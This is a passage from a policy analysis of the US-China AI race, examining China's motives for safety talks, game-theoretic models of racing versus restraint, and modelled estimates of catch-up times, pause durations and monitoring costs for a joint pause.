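A skeptic might read Beijing's interest in AI governance as a bid for chips, and official texts give this reading some support. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that Xi's July speech combined an appeal for global governance with objections to "overstretching" national security, presumably a reference to American export controls. TC260 is more direct. The security risks listed in its 2026 framework include "individual countries" that use export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software, so official Chinese usage treats American chip policy as an AI safety problem.

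American critics of the controls make a related argument. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, argues that the controls have blocked an international safety regime, because no guardrails can work worldwide without China.

Still, the claim that Beijing wants safety talks only to get chips is an inference. The public record contains no offer to trade safety commitments for export licences, and Beijing turned down the H200 when Washington made it available. The timing in November also counts slightly against the claim. New American limits on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November, the day Xi called in Shenzhen for cooperation on AI safety, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. A government that valued the talks only as leverage might have suspended them in protest, though it might also have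 decided that it needed them more than ever. Leaders can want both fewer accidents and more chips, and an American negotiator doesn't need to know which matters more to them to check whether they keep a promise.

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, has a different explanation for why China agreed to talk. He told CNBC in May, in remarks relayed by Clawdbytes (2026), that the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" about AI because "we are in the lead". If he is right, China would have no reason to talk if the United States gave up its lead. But Chinese leaders were already asking for cooperation in 2025. Premier Li Qiang called for a global consensus on AI's security risks that July (Dawn, *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*, 2025), and later that year Xi told Trump that AI was a promising area for cooperation, though the American side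 did not acknowledge having discussed it. The American lead may explain some of China's interest, but Bessent offered no evidence that it explains most of it.

### Two episodes from 2026

The closest thing to a test of whether China would answer American restraint came in June, when US restrictions imposed on safety grounds led Anthropic to withdraw its two best models. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released an open-weight model the next day and used the withdrawal to market it, advertising that customers anywhere could download it without fear of losing access. This was a poor test of reciprocity, though, because the US had asked China for nothing in return and had framed the measure as keeping technology from foreigners.

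But by October, Moonshot had cut its model's hacking skills, and two ministries had proposed restricting exports of hacking tools. Brian Tse, Concordia's founder, had told Sixth Tone in July that he was hearing more discussion in China of the danger frontier models pose to critical infrastructure. Both countries thus moved to limit the same ability within about five months. Nothing shows that China was responding to American restraint. The simpler explanation is that Chinese officials saw the same attacks as everyone else and feared for their own networks.

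Graylin and Rosenwasser write that if American caution ever depended on Chinese reciprocity, "the reciprocity had already been there". That stretches the meaning of reciprocity, because China adopted its rules for domestic reasons, mostly before the United States had comparable ones, and would probably keep them whatever Congress did. China's record does give reason to expect it to match particular American guardrails. Beijing already reviews models before release, so matching American tests would require little change, and it has its own reasons to keep hacking tools away from criminals. According to the Lawfare article, neither government will be happy once anyone can download a powerful one. The record gives no similar reason to expect China to match a pacing rule. Beijing has never slowed its frontier developers for the sake of safety, and it changed a rule that threatened to set them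 back by months.

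## Is the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which holding back never pays?

The race is a prisoner's dilemma if both governments think a disaster is fairly unlikely, or if each cares a great deal about staying ahead of the other. If they think racing is more dangerous than that, holding back can be the better choice even for a selfish government, though often only if the rival holds back too. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how much of the argument about restraint depends on how dangerous AI is, but it cannot measure that danger.

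Its models fit pacing rules best, since light rules barely reduce a country's lead.

### One race, three games

Suppose two countries each choose whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are invented. A country that leads alone scores 100, and the other scores 0. If they end up equal, because both raced or both held back, each scores 50. If there is a disaster, each scores −100 instead, whoever caused it. If both hold back, there is no disaster.

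Suppose the chance of disaster is 10 percent if one country races and 20 percent if both do. A country that races alone can expect 80 on average (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100). The country it leaves behind can expect −10, because it gains nothing and shares the risk. If both race, each can expect 20 (0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100). Racing is therefore better whatever the rival does. It yields 80 rather than 50 if the rival holds back, and 20 rather than −10 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries race and expect 20 each, although each would get 50 if both held back.

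If the chances rise to 30 and 40 percent, racing alone is worth 40, less than the 50 from mutual restraint. But a country that holds back while its rival races can expect −30, compared with −10 if it races too. Each country therefore does best by doing what the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the other to wander off.

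Finally, suppose the chance is 10 percent if one country races but 60 percent if both do, perhaps because two rushed programmes leave no time for testing. Racing alone is worth 80 again. Racing together is worth −40, which is worse than the −10 of being left behind, so each country wants to race only if the other doesn't. This game is called chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses.

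| Chance of disaster if one races / both race | If the rival holds back | If the rival races | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 20% | Hold back 50, race 80 | Hold back −10, race 20 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30% / 40% | Hold back 50, race 40 | Hold back −30, race −10 | Stag hunt |
| 10% / 60% | Hold back 50, race 80 | Hold back −10, race −40 | Chicken |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country never gains by holding back unless it gets something in return. Both countries would gain from an agreement to hold back, but each would also gain by cheating on it. In the stag hunt, neither country wants to cheat as long as it trusts the other. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. In chicken, by contrast, a country that is confident its rival will hold back should race.

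*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Katzke and Futerman, argues that a race to superintelligence would be a stag hunt, or "trust dilemma", because it would risk both a great-power war and a loss of control. If each country could see whether the other was complying, neither would have a reason to cheat, since the other would notice and start racing again.

### How beliefs about the danger change the game

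In the example, racing against a restrained rival is the better choice only if the chance of disaster from one country's racing is below 25 percent. Two officials who agree about everything else may still give their president opposite advice if one puts that chance at 20 percent and the other at 30 percent. The threshold depends on how bad the disaster would be. If each country lost 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to about 4.5 percent.

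Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma also depends on how much the winner gains. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that the winner would not obviously gain a decisive advantage. Suppose the leader gets 60 and the follower 40, instead of 100 and 0. With the original risks of 10 and 20 percent, racing alone is worth 44, less than the 50 from mutual restraint. Being left behind is worth 26, more than the 20 from racing together. Holding back is now better whatever the rival does. Anyone who doubts that the winner takes all should therefore also doubt that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, even if they think AI is fairly safe.

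In real situations, it is often unclear which game people are playing. To build *GT-HARMBENCH*, a test of AI models' behaviour, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model match 604 AI risks involving several actors to six standard games. The model matched each risk to three of them on average, partly because it had been asked to match generously.

The strongest reason to distrust any single table of payoffs is that the two governments may believe different numbers. Suppose one believes the 10 and 20 percent of the prisoner's dilemma, and the other believes the 30 and 40 percent of the stag hunt. The first government races whatever the other does. The second would prefer to hold back if its rival did too, but because its rival will race, it races as well. If the second government instead believes the numbers are 10 and 60 percent, it holds back and lets the first win, which is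 roughly what American critics of restraint fear.

Governments will probably disagree about the balance of power in AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect this because nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. They also expect leaders who have never dealt with superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction.

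Each government also has reasons to misstate what it believes. In chicken, it gains by seeming unafraid, because a rival that expects it to race will give way. In a stag hunt, it gains by showing worry, which makes its promise to hold back more credible. So when Trump calls the danger a hoax, or Beijing calls a warning fearmongering, outsiders can't easily tell whether the statement is a belief or a bargaining position.

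### When governments care about who is ahead

The example assumes that each country cares only about its own result, but rivals may also care about the gap between them. A simple way to allow for this is to subtract a fraction of the rival's result from each country's own.

Rivalry of this kind turns the stag hunt above into a prisoner's dilemma whenever the fraction is above one-eighth. If the fraction is one-half, for example, mutual restraint is worth 25 (50 − 25), while racing alone is worth 55 (40 + 15), because half of the rival's loss of 30 now counts in the racer's favour. Racing together is worth −5 and being left behind is worth −50. Racing is now better whatever the rival does, although the risks are still 30 and 40 percent.

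This is a serious objection to treating the race as a stag hunt, since "whoever wins AI wins" is a claim about relative position. But a government that cared only about relative position would regard a disaster that ruined both countries equally as a draw. Some officials might think this way about an expensive cyberattack, but it is hard to believe they would about a disaster that could kill most of their own citizens. So the worse the disaster a government has in mind, the less relative position should matter to it.

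### Why more rivals and more knowledge can raise the risk

In a prisoner's dilemma each country has only two options, but an AI developer can also choose how much safety to give up. Most later work on this choice starts from *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). In their model, several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

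A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win between 0 and 1, depending on how hostile the teams are, and at full hostility that win is worth 0, the same as a disaster. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster at full hostility when ability ranges from 0 to 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
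| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

Extra rivals usually raise the risk because a team with less chance of winning has less to lose by cutting corners, and because the two best teams are likely to be closer in ability. Knowledge of rivals' abilities also raises the risk, because a leader that can see a rival close behind knows that giving up a little safety may decide the race. When everyone's ability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the level of hostility, up to a maximum of 1. A team that is 0.3 ahead of a fully hostile rival takes 30 percent of the possible precautions, and halving the hostility doubles that to 60 percent.

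Armstrong and colleagues find some exceptions. Extra teams make the race safer when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. The race can also be safer when teams know each other's abilities than when they know only their own, if hostility is low and ability matters little.

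The model assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck by adding a measure of "decisiveness", which is how strongly a small advantage in performance affects the odds of winning. If one country is 0.1 ahead, its chance of winning is 55 percent at a decisiveness of 2 and 88 percent at 20.

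This changes the conclusion about how information affects danger. Two countries that know each other's ability can see that they are far apart and have little reason to take risks, or that they are close, in which case both cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in the case they plot. Below that, secrecy is more dangerous, because a country that wrongly believes it is behind takes risks to catch up. Their example is the late 1950s, when the United States wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles and built so quickly that by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4.

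Published test scores give both countries a fairly good idea of how close their released models are, but not of what their laboratories are holding back. Whether that knowledge helps depends on how decisive the race is. If self-improving AI will turn a lead of a few months into permanent dominance, as some people think, then the race is highly decisive, and this model of the race predicts the most corner-cutting when the two countries are close and know it.

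Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser, too, can cause a disaster. Both countries then spend less on safety, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. Such a race seems closer to the real situation than one in which only the winner's model is dangerous. A country that cares a lot about avoiding disaster also takes fewer precautions when its rival is reckless than when its rival is careful.

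### Could a country pause out of self-interest?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues drop this assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) and find that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest. In their model, two countries each choose to race or pause. The chance of catastrophe is zero if the winner paused and 15 percent if it raced, a figure taken from surveys of AI researchers.

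Much then depends on how bad each country thinks the catastrophe would be, compared with the value of winning safely. For two bitter rivals that are exactly level, the paper's formulas give these results under its lower setting for technological uncertainty:

- If the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a win is good, both race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt.
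- Above 8.9 times, each country should pause even if the other races.

More uncertainty about who would win makes a pause more attractive. If that uncertainty doubles, the upper threshold drops from 8.9 to about 2.2, because a country can be less confident that cutting corners will win it the race.

A leading country may have reason to pause alone. Suppose it is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time if both countries race or both pause, and both consider the catastrophe twice as bad as a win is good. The leader then does better by pausing even if the other races, although this cuts its chance of winning to 62 percent. The country behind keeps racing because it has a real chance of overtaking a cautious leader. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". Restraint gives the rival an opening but can still be the leader's best choice, so the result supports both sides of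 the American argument.

The model's assumptions rather favor restraint, though. A country that pauses is less likely to win but still can, and if it does, its AI is perfectly safe. A real moratorium might leave a country with no chance of winning while it lasted, and real precautions would probably remove only part of the danger. The paper argues that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, but much of its evidence is open letters, American opinion polls and official steps from 2023 and 2024. Trump has since revoked one of those steps, Biden's executive order. Almost none of the evidence concerns what Chinese leaders believe.

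Other assumptions would matter too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race that unfolds over time and also find that racing is the only possible outcome when the risk is low, and restraint is the only one when it is high.

### Why a country might race at terrible odds

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes nearly the opposite, that the size of the catastrophe may not deter anyone. Suppose that the winner gains 100, each country loses 100 in a disaster, and a country spends 10 to launch the AI, with a 50 percent chance that the launch ends in disaster. The country that launches first can expect −10 (50 − 50 − 10), but a country that waits while its rival launches can expect −50, because it shares the disaster and gets none of the prize. A country therefore launches to avoid the larger expected loss.

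If the disaster were ten times worse, launching first would be worth −460 and waiting −500. Launching would still be better by 40, as before, because both countries suffer the disaster whoever causes it, so its harm cancels out of the comparison. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of cases in which a country launches even though it expects to lose by doing so, and this range grows as the disaster gets worse.

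The pressure is stronger if each country thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Each can then justify launching first as a way to reduce the risk to the world, and the worse the potential disaster, the stronger that justification seems. Amodei reasons similarly when he worries that Chinese projects would be less careful, although he concludes that the democracies should slow down without giving up their lead.

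This argument depends on the assumption that the rival will launch anyway, at the same risk. Tan compares the two countries' payoffs once somebody has launched, and leaves out the case in which nobody does. In the earlier example, this means looking only at the column in which the rival races and assuming that two racers are no more dangerous than one, so racing always wins. Tan acknowledges the difference, noting that a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, whose model begins before the race, finds that a high enough risk can make mutual restraint stable.

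The model is therefore a good warning about the last stage of a race, when each side believes the other is about to launch, but it describes late 2026 less well. China turned down better chips for the sake of its own industry, and Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If the American government assumed that China was racing, it could help push China into doing so.

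Tan proposes penalizing whoever launches an unsafe AI and guaranteeing the loser of the race a share of the prize. No court could collect such a penalty from a superpower. Two governments could at least negotiate a shared prize, but in the numerical example the race remains wasteful until the loser is guaranteed about 45 percent, and neither government has offered anything close to that.

### Governments are not single players

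All these models treat a country as one person with one set of aims, which is probably their least realistic assumption. Roussel and colleagues concede that an American party trying to keep the presidency may favour short-term choices that are bad for the country. In the stag hunt above, suppose a president expects any disaster to come after leaving office and so counts the harm to each country as 30 instead of 100. For the president, racing alone is then worth 61, mutual restraint 50, racing together 18 and being left behind −9. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the president faces a prisoner's dilemma even though the country faces a stag hunt.

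People inside one government also disagree about the danger. According to *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, military planners, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and political leaders judge the uncertainties differently. The decision to race also isn't simply up to Washington or Beijing, because companies do most of the racing, partly against competitors in their own country. A government that wants to hold back has to make them stop. To the laboratories, then, the race may look more like the five-team model than the two-team one.

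But divided governments don't always favour racing. California and New York passed safety laws while the White House was trying to stop states from regulating AI, and more than a thousand AI lab employees asked for tools to slow their own industry down. A model that treats each country as a single player would not have predicted either development.

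## How long could one side slow down before the other overtook it?

The best-known estimate is that Chinese laboratories would need about a year to catch up if American ones stopped improving their models. Under assumptions less favourable to the Americans, which are at least as plausible, it would take six to nine months. If American laboratories only slowed down, they could stay ahead indefinitely, provided they still improved their models faster than Chinese ones could without American help. These figures come from modelling and informed guesses, since no leading country has tried either stopping or slowing down.

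### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

The one-year estimate comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months. It expects China to take longer than that to catch up because much of China's progress comes from copying, and China would have nothing new to copy if the US stopped.

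The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this judgement into an equation:

follower's speed = a + δ × (F − F_B)

F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's. The follower's own research adds *a* each month, and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap. In the full version, *a* grows as the follower gets more compute and better models to help with the research. The earlier example of how copying keeps China close has the same form.

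Suppose both countries advance 1 unit a month and the follower is six months behind, so the gap is 6 units. The follower gets 0.8 of its monthly unit from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower closes the first half of the gap in just under four months. By then diffusion, which shrinks with the gap, supplies only 0.4 units a month, so the second half takes more than eight months. The follower therefore needs about 12 months to catch up, twice the original lead.

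In Gan's full model, diffusion accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Gan didn't measure that figure, but calculated how much diffusion would make the AI Futures Project's six-month lead consistent with its 12-month catch-up. In the simpler version of the model, an eight-month lead would imply 58 percent, and a four-month lead 94 percent. The model therefore explains how a six-month lead could take the follower a year to close, but it isn't independent evidence that closing it would take a year.

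There is reason to suspect that catching up would take less time. Gan's follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would support, while China has roughly 10 to 14 percent of America's compute. Gan also models stronger followers that are still six months behind. One that does as much research as about 7 percent of the leader's compute would support catches up in 9.1 months, and one at about 18 percent catches up in 7.6 months. China would fall between the two if its laboratories used their chips as well as American laboratories do.

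A smaller lead would also shorten the time. Raschka's comparison of public models suggests a three-month lead. With that lead, the US could slow down for about six months before China overtook it, if China relied on copying as heavily as in the example above.

### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that slows down can keep part of its lead, as the earlier example of copying showed, but the follower could then catch up sooner if the leader later had to stop completely. In the six-month example, dropping to half speed shrinks the gap from 6 units towards 2.25. If the leader stopped at a gap of 2.25, the follower would catch up in about 7 months, compared with 12 from the original gap. A leader that goes slower than 0.2 units a month, the follower's pace without copying, eventually falls behind unless it finishes first.

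"Finishing" is the future period that Gan models, from when AI fully automates coding to when it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. The AI Futures Project supposes that this period would last 18 months at full speed, and its members' median dates for the start range from 2027 to 2030. Gan assumes that a laboratory at full speed uses half its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and the rest for customers.

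In Gan's calibration, a leader could cut that half to 0.86 percent and still stay ahead. The figure is so low partly because research speed depends on the square root of compute, so a quarter of the compute still gives half the speed, and partly because the follower is so weak. If the follower had a tenth of the leader's compute and used it equally well, the leader would need about 5 percent under the same formula. That would still be a drastic slowdown, stretching the 18 months to about 33, and near the end the leader would have almost no time to react to a surprise.

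### What the extra time could buy, and at what price

In Gan's scenario, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80 percent if both countries race. That figure is based on a 75 percent risk for a single full-speed programme, a number the AI Futures Project offered "for the sake of example" and Gan treats as the upper end of a range. If the leader pauses for 12 months and moves its research compute to safety, the global risk falls to 29 percent.

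Most of that improvement depends on the assumption that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger for both, perhaps by using its AI to defend against the other's. If the follower continues until it finishes too, the leader's pause lowers the global risk only from 99 to 94 percent. Anyone who cites the 29 percent to argue for a unilateral pause should mention that assumption.

The fear of being overtaken also limits what a domestic rule can achieve. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), leaves China out and models how fast three American laboratories would go. Racing one another, they would take 18 months and run a 75 percent risk. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the risk would fall to 6 percent. But if the rule could delay them by at most 12 months, to keep a foreign rival from catching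 up, the risk would fall only to 47 percent. Restraint by one laboratory alone achieves much less than a common rule. The White House accord of September 2026 leaves each company free to choose its speed, so in this model it does not slow the race.

In the same model, halving capability research from 50 to 25 percent of compute delays the finish by only about four months. Delaying it by a full year requires cutting that research to about 8 percent of compute.

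*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) estimates what customers would lose. It treats the lead over a rival as a deadline, so no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late. A laboratory first puts all its compute into safety research, then follows its original development schedule. Because compute doubles every six months, a laboratory that starts a year late has four times as many chips. It can keep to the schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half and continue safety research with the rest.

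In one version of this plan, the risk falls from 75 to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. They get nothing in the first two years, and a company would need other income or government support to survive that long without selling anything. Customers would lose less if regulators knew that safety research worked well. At the productivity Gan assumes, the plan with the smallest loss spends 7.5 months on safety first, and customers lose 4.1 percent of the value over five years.

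The productivity of safety research is the least supported number in the calculation, because nobody has measured how much danger a month of research removes. If a month removes less than 57 percent of what Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the danger limit and the deadline.

### Rules that lower risk at home and raise it in the world

Gan tests two domestic pacing rules proposed by the AI Futures Project and finds that both lower the risk from the leader's own programme but raise the global risk if the follower races. A risk ceiling caps the monthly chance of catastrophe, and a laboratory near the cap must slow down and do more safety work. A research lag bars laboratories from using their newest models for AI research, so they must use models that are, for example, nine months old. The ceiling cuts the risk from the leader's programme from 75 to 65 percent, and the lag cuts it to 68 percent.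 With the follower racing, the ceiling raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent, and the lag raises it to 87 percent.

| What the leader does while the follower races | Global risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Global risk if the follower also runs to the finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Spends 5% of compute on capability research and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
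| Races, but moves compute from customers until safety has 25% | 57% | 99% |
| Accepts a research lag | 87% | 97% |
| Accepts a risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

The ceiling and the lag do badly because they slow the leader near the end, when AI is most capable and most dangerous. The follower almost catches up while the leader waits, so two very dangerous programmes exist side by side for longer. Gan also assumes that the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. Under the ceiling, the chance that the follower causes the catastrophe rises from 13 to 47 percent. The 5 percent rule spreads the delay over the whole period, so less of it falls near the end.

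This is nearly the reverse of the AI Futures Project's advice. The group likes risk-based rules partly because they slow development late, when caution matters most and better AI can help with the safety work. Its version might do better than Gan's fixed ceiling, because it would set the limit with China in mind and relax it if China sped up. The group also concedes that extra time at lower capability may be preferable while theft and distillation are easy. Gan's result is a good reason to check how any pacing rule fares against a racing rival before adopting it, but the ranking could change with different assumptions about the rival.

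Security against copying looks more useful than either rule. Halving the rate of diffusion extends the time before the follower catches up from 12 months to about 15, and the global risk falls from 29 to 18 percent if the leader uses all of that time. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, extends the time to 13.3 months, and using all of it lowers the risk to 24 percent. Diffusion matters more here because the follower in the model gets four-fifths of its progress that way. Chip controls would look better against a China that did more of its own research.

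### Why a joint pause gets harder to keep

If both countries pause for 12 months, the global risk is 27 percent, only slightly lower than the 29 percent from an American pause alone. A joint pause helps mainly because it can last longer. A two-year joint pause lowers the risk to 7 percent and a three-year pause to 2.3 percent, again assuming that the first country to finish makes everyone safe. Without that assumption, the risk with a two-year joint pause is 79 percent.

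During a joint pause, both countries would keep buying chips. The gap between their best models would stay the same, but a secret programme started later would have more compute and close the gap sooner. A follower that began cheating at the start of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen capability. If it began after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. Gan calls the time a country has to act on a secret advance the "response window". It equals the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme.

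The AI Futures Project shares the worry that unused compute could fuel a very fast race if an agreement broke down, and calls this compute "dry tinder". Tan also finds that verification slows the race during development but adds instability near the end, when one country could break out.

To work out how long an agreement could last, Gan gives each outcome a value, the same for both countries:

- A joint pause is worth 2.5.
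- A secret advance that nobody stops in time is worth 3.2 to the cheater.
- An open race is worth 1.0.
- Waiting while the rival advances is worth 0.6.

Without monitoring, the two countries are back in the prisoner's dilemma, and both race. Monitoring changes this because a country caught cheating in time ends up in an open race, with a payoff of 1.0 instead of the 3.2 it would get from cheating undetected. If the chance of being caught is 32 percent, cheating has an expected payoff of about 2.5 (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2), which is no better than pausing.

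A shorter window requires more intensive, and so more expensive, monitoring to give the same chance of catching a cheater. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause instead of a race. At the price Gan assumes, monitoring costs more than that once the window falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9.

| Assumption | Last month in which the joint pause can hold |
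|---|---|
| Main case | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research, and inspectors confirm it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It cannot start |

Equal safety research helps because it makes the joint pause safer, and so more valuable. Cheating becomes less tempting and both governments will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.4 months is enough. With cheap monitoring, the 31.8-month figure marks when the game stops applying, rather than a breaking point. Gan's pause is due to end after 36 months, and from month 31.8 a cheater could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart.

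A follower that has as much compute as the leader, but is still six months behind and relies entirely on its own research, catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main case, which is more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin. This is awkward for Washington because chip controls that keep China behind would make an agreement last longer, but they are also among China's main complaints about American policy.

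### How much depends on the chosen numbers

In the model, the window shrinks because capabilities are frozen while compute grows, and it shrinks in every variation Gan tries that has a window at all. The dates, however, depend on the values 2.5, 3.2, 1.0 and 0.6 and on the price of monitoring, all of which Gan chose for illustration. Gan writes that "no evidence guides" two of the main inputs to those four values: what a country gains from survival and what it gains from control. Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

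Small changes in the stakes can change the date a lot. If the leader expected 55 percent of the control after an open race instead of 50, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the pause would last only until month 10.8.

The governments in the game also see less danger than the rest of the paper assumes. They put the chance of catastrophe at 40 percent if both race, compared with 80 percent in the scenario. If they believed the scenario's figure, the leader would be too frightened to restart even after catching the follower cheating, so threatening to restart would not deter cheating. The threat would become credible only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement could then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a single full-speed programme carried a 25 percent risk instead of 75, cooperation would be worth so little that the agreement would end almost immediately.

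Gan's agreement game also assumes that a country loses something important as soon as its rival passes its frozen capability. But in the same calibration, a leader that paused for all 36 months while the follower cheated would still finish first, in month 39.6, because it researches much faster once it restarts. If only the finish counted, the follower would have little reason to cheat. The time it takes the follower to overtake matters if a country can do lasting damage with a temporary lead, for example through a cyberattack. RAND separately models when economic feedback turns a temporary lead into a lasting one, a question Gan answers by assumption.

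Even a successful deterrent in this model would leave most officials uneasy. If a 32 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter a cheater, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10 percent at the start of the pause would leave each country worse off by about 5.2 on Gan's scale, more than three times what cooperation is worth to it.

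### Could rivals slow down without an agreement?

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two rivals would slow down out of self-interest, without a treaty or inspectors, if each could see how capable the other was. They model the rivals as firms that care only about profit, but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, the level of AI that people know how to handle, rises at a fixed speed g. AI below the threshold is harmless. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the chance of disaster can grow as that firm moves further above the threshold. Each firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's.

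Under the racing strategy, both firms always go at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level at the threshold advance exactly as fast as the threshold does. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader lets it catch up unless safety is so far behind that waiting isn't worthwhile. Restraint in this model therefore means giving up the lead, which goes further than Amodei's plan.

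Profits grow at the rate α − β if both firms race and at g(α − β) if both pace. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth, and joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when the danger from racing is at least that large. Fudenberg and Koh measure this danger as an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would give racing the same value as it has under the actual risk, which may rise over time.

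In the numerical example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one-half, so the extra growth is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, well below the effective hazard of 0.9. Future profits, discounted at a rate of 3, are then worth 0.40 times a firm's current profit if both firms pace and about 0.345 times if both race.

Both firms would prefer to pace, but as in a stag hunt, each will race if it expects the other to. Suppose one firm has a small lead and slows down to let the other catch up. Slowing down is worth about 0.37 to the leader if the rival then paces too. If the rival keeps racing, it is worth 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 the leader would get from racing all along.

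Slowing down against a rival that never does becomes worthwhile only at a higher level of danger. The firm gives up growth in its own profit, (1 − g)α, and gets no relief in return, because the rival's capability rises just as fast as before. In the example this second cutoff is 1.0, which gives three regions:

- If the effective hazard is below 0.5, racing is stable and permanent joint pacing is not.
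- Between 0.5 and 1.0, either is stable, and the result depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above 1.0, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not.

Faster progress in safety lowers both cutoffs. If the hazard above the threshold were a constant 0.9, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 would lower the upper cutoff to 0.8, and a previously stable race would become unstable. Governments could therefore encourage restraint by funding safety research, without persuading anyone to trust a rival. But the model takes g as given, so it does not show how much research would be needed.

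These results do not apply directly to governments. A government would presumably count the people a disaster killed as well as the lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that counting wider losses makes pacing easier to sustain. A government that wanted above all to stay ahead would find pacing harder, since the leader has to let its rival catch up. The paper's numbers are also not based on measured risks, and its unit of time does not correspond to a fixed number of months.

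### Hidden models

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see the other's progress. Real laboratories use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a rival learns of a new capability. A firm can then race in secret for the length of the delay. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the cheater has a lead that the rival cannot close. The cheater earns extra profit until a disaster happens, or indefinitely if none does.

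In the middle region, pacing can survive only a short delay, at most about 0.6 of the model's time units with the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9. In the region of highest danger, pacing can survive any delay, because a firm would not want to race even in secret.

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. If they cannot observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping the other will stop first.

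Outside evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release. Anthropic promised evaluators pre-release access in September, which suggests that one of the conditions for pacing may be improving among American companies. The delay could be much longer between governments, since a secret military programme might never release its models.

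## What happened in the past when one rival held back first?

When one country held back first, its rival sometimes did the same within days and sometimes ignored the restraint for years. In one case, the rival secretly built a vast weapons programme while the other side held back. These cases don't show that holding back simply benefits the other side. But they are less encouraging for AI than supporters of restraint might hope, because countries mostly volunteered to give up things they no longer valued much.

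### Biological weapons

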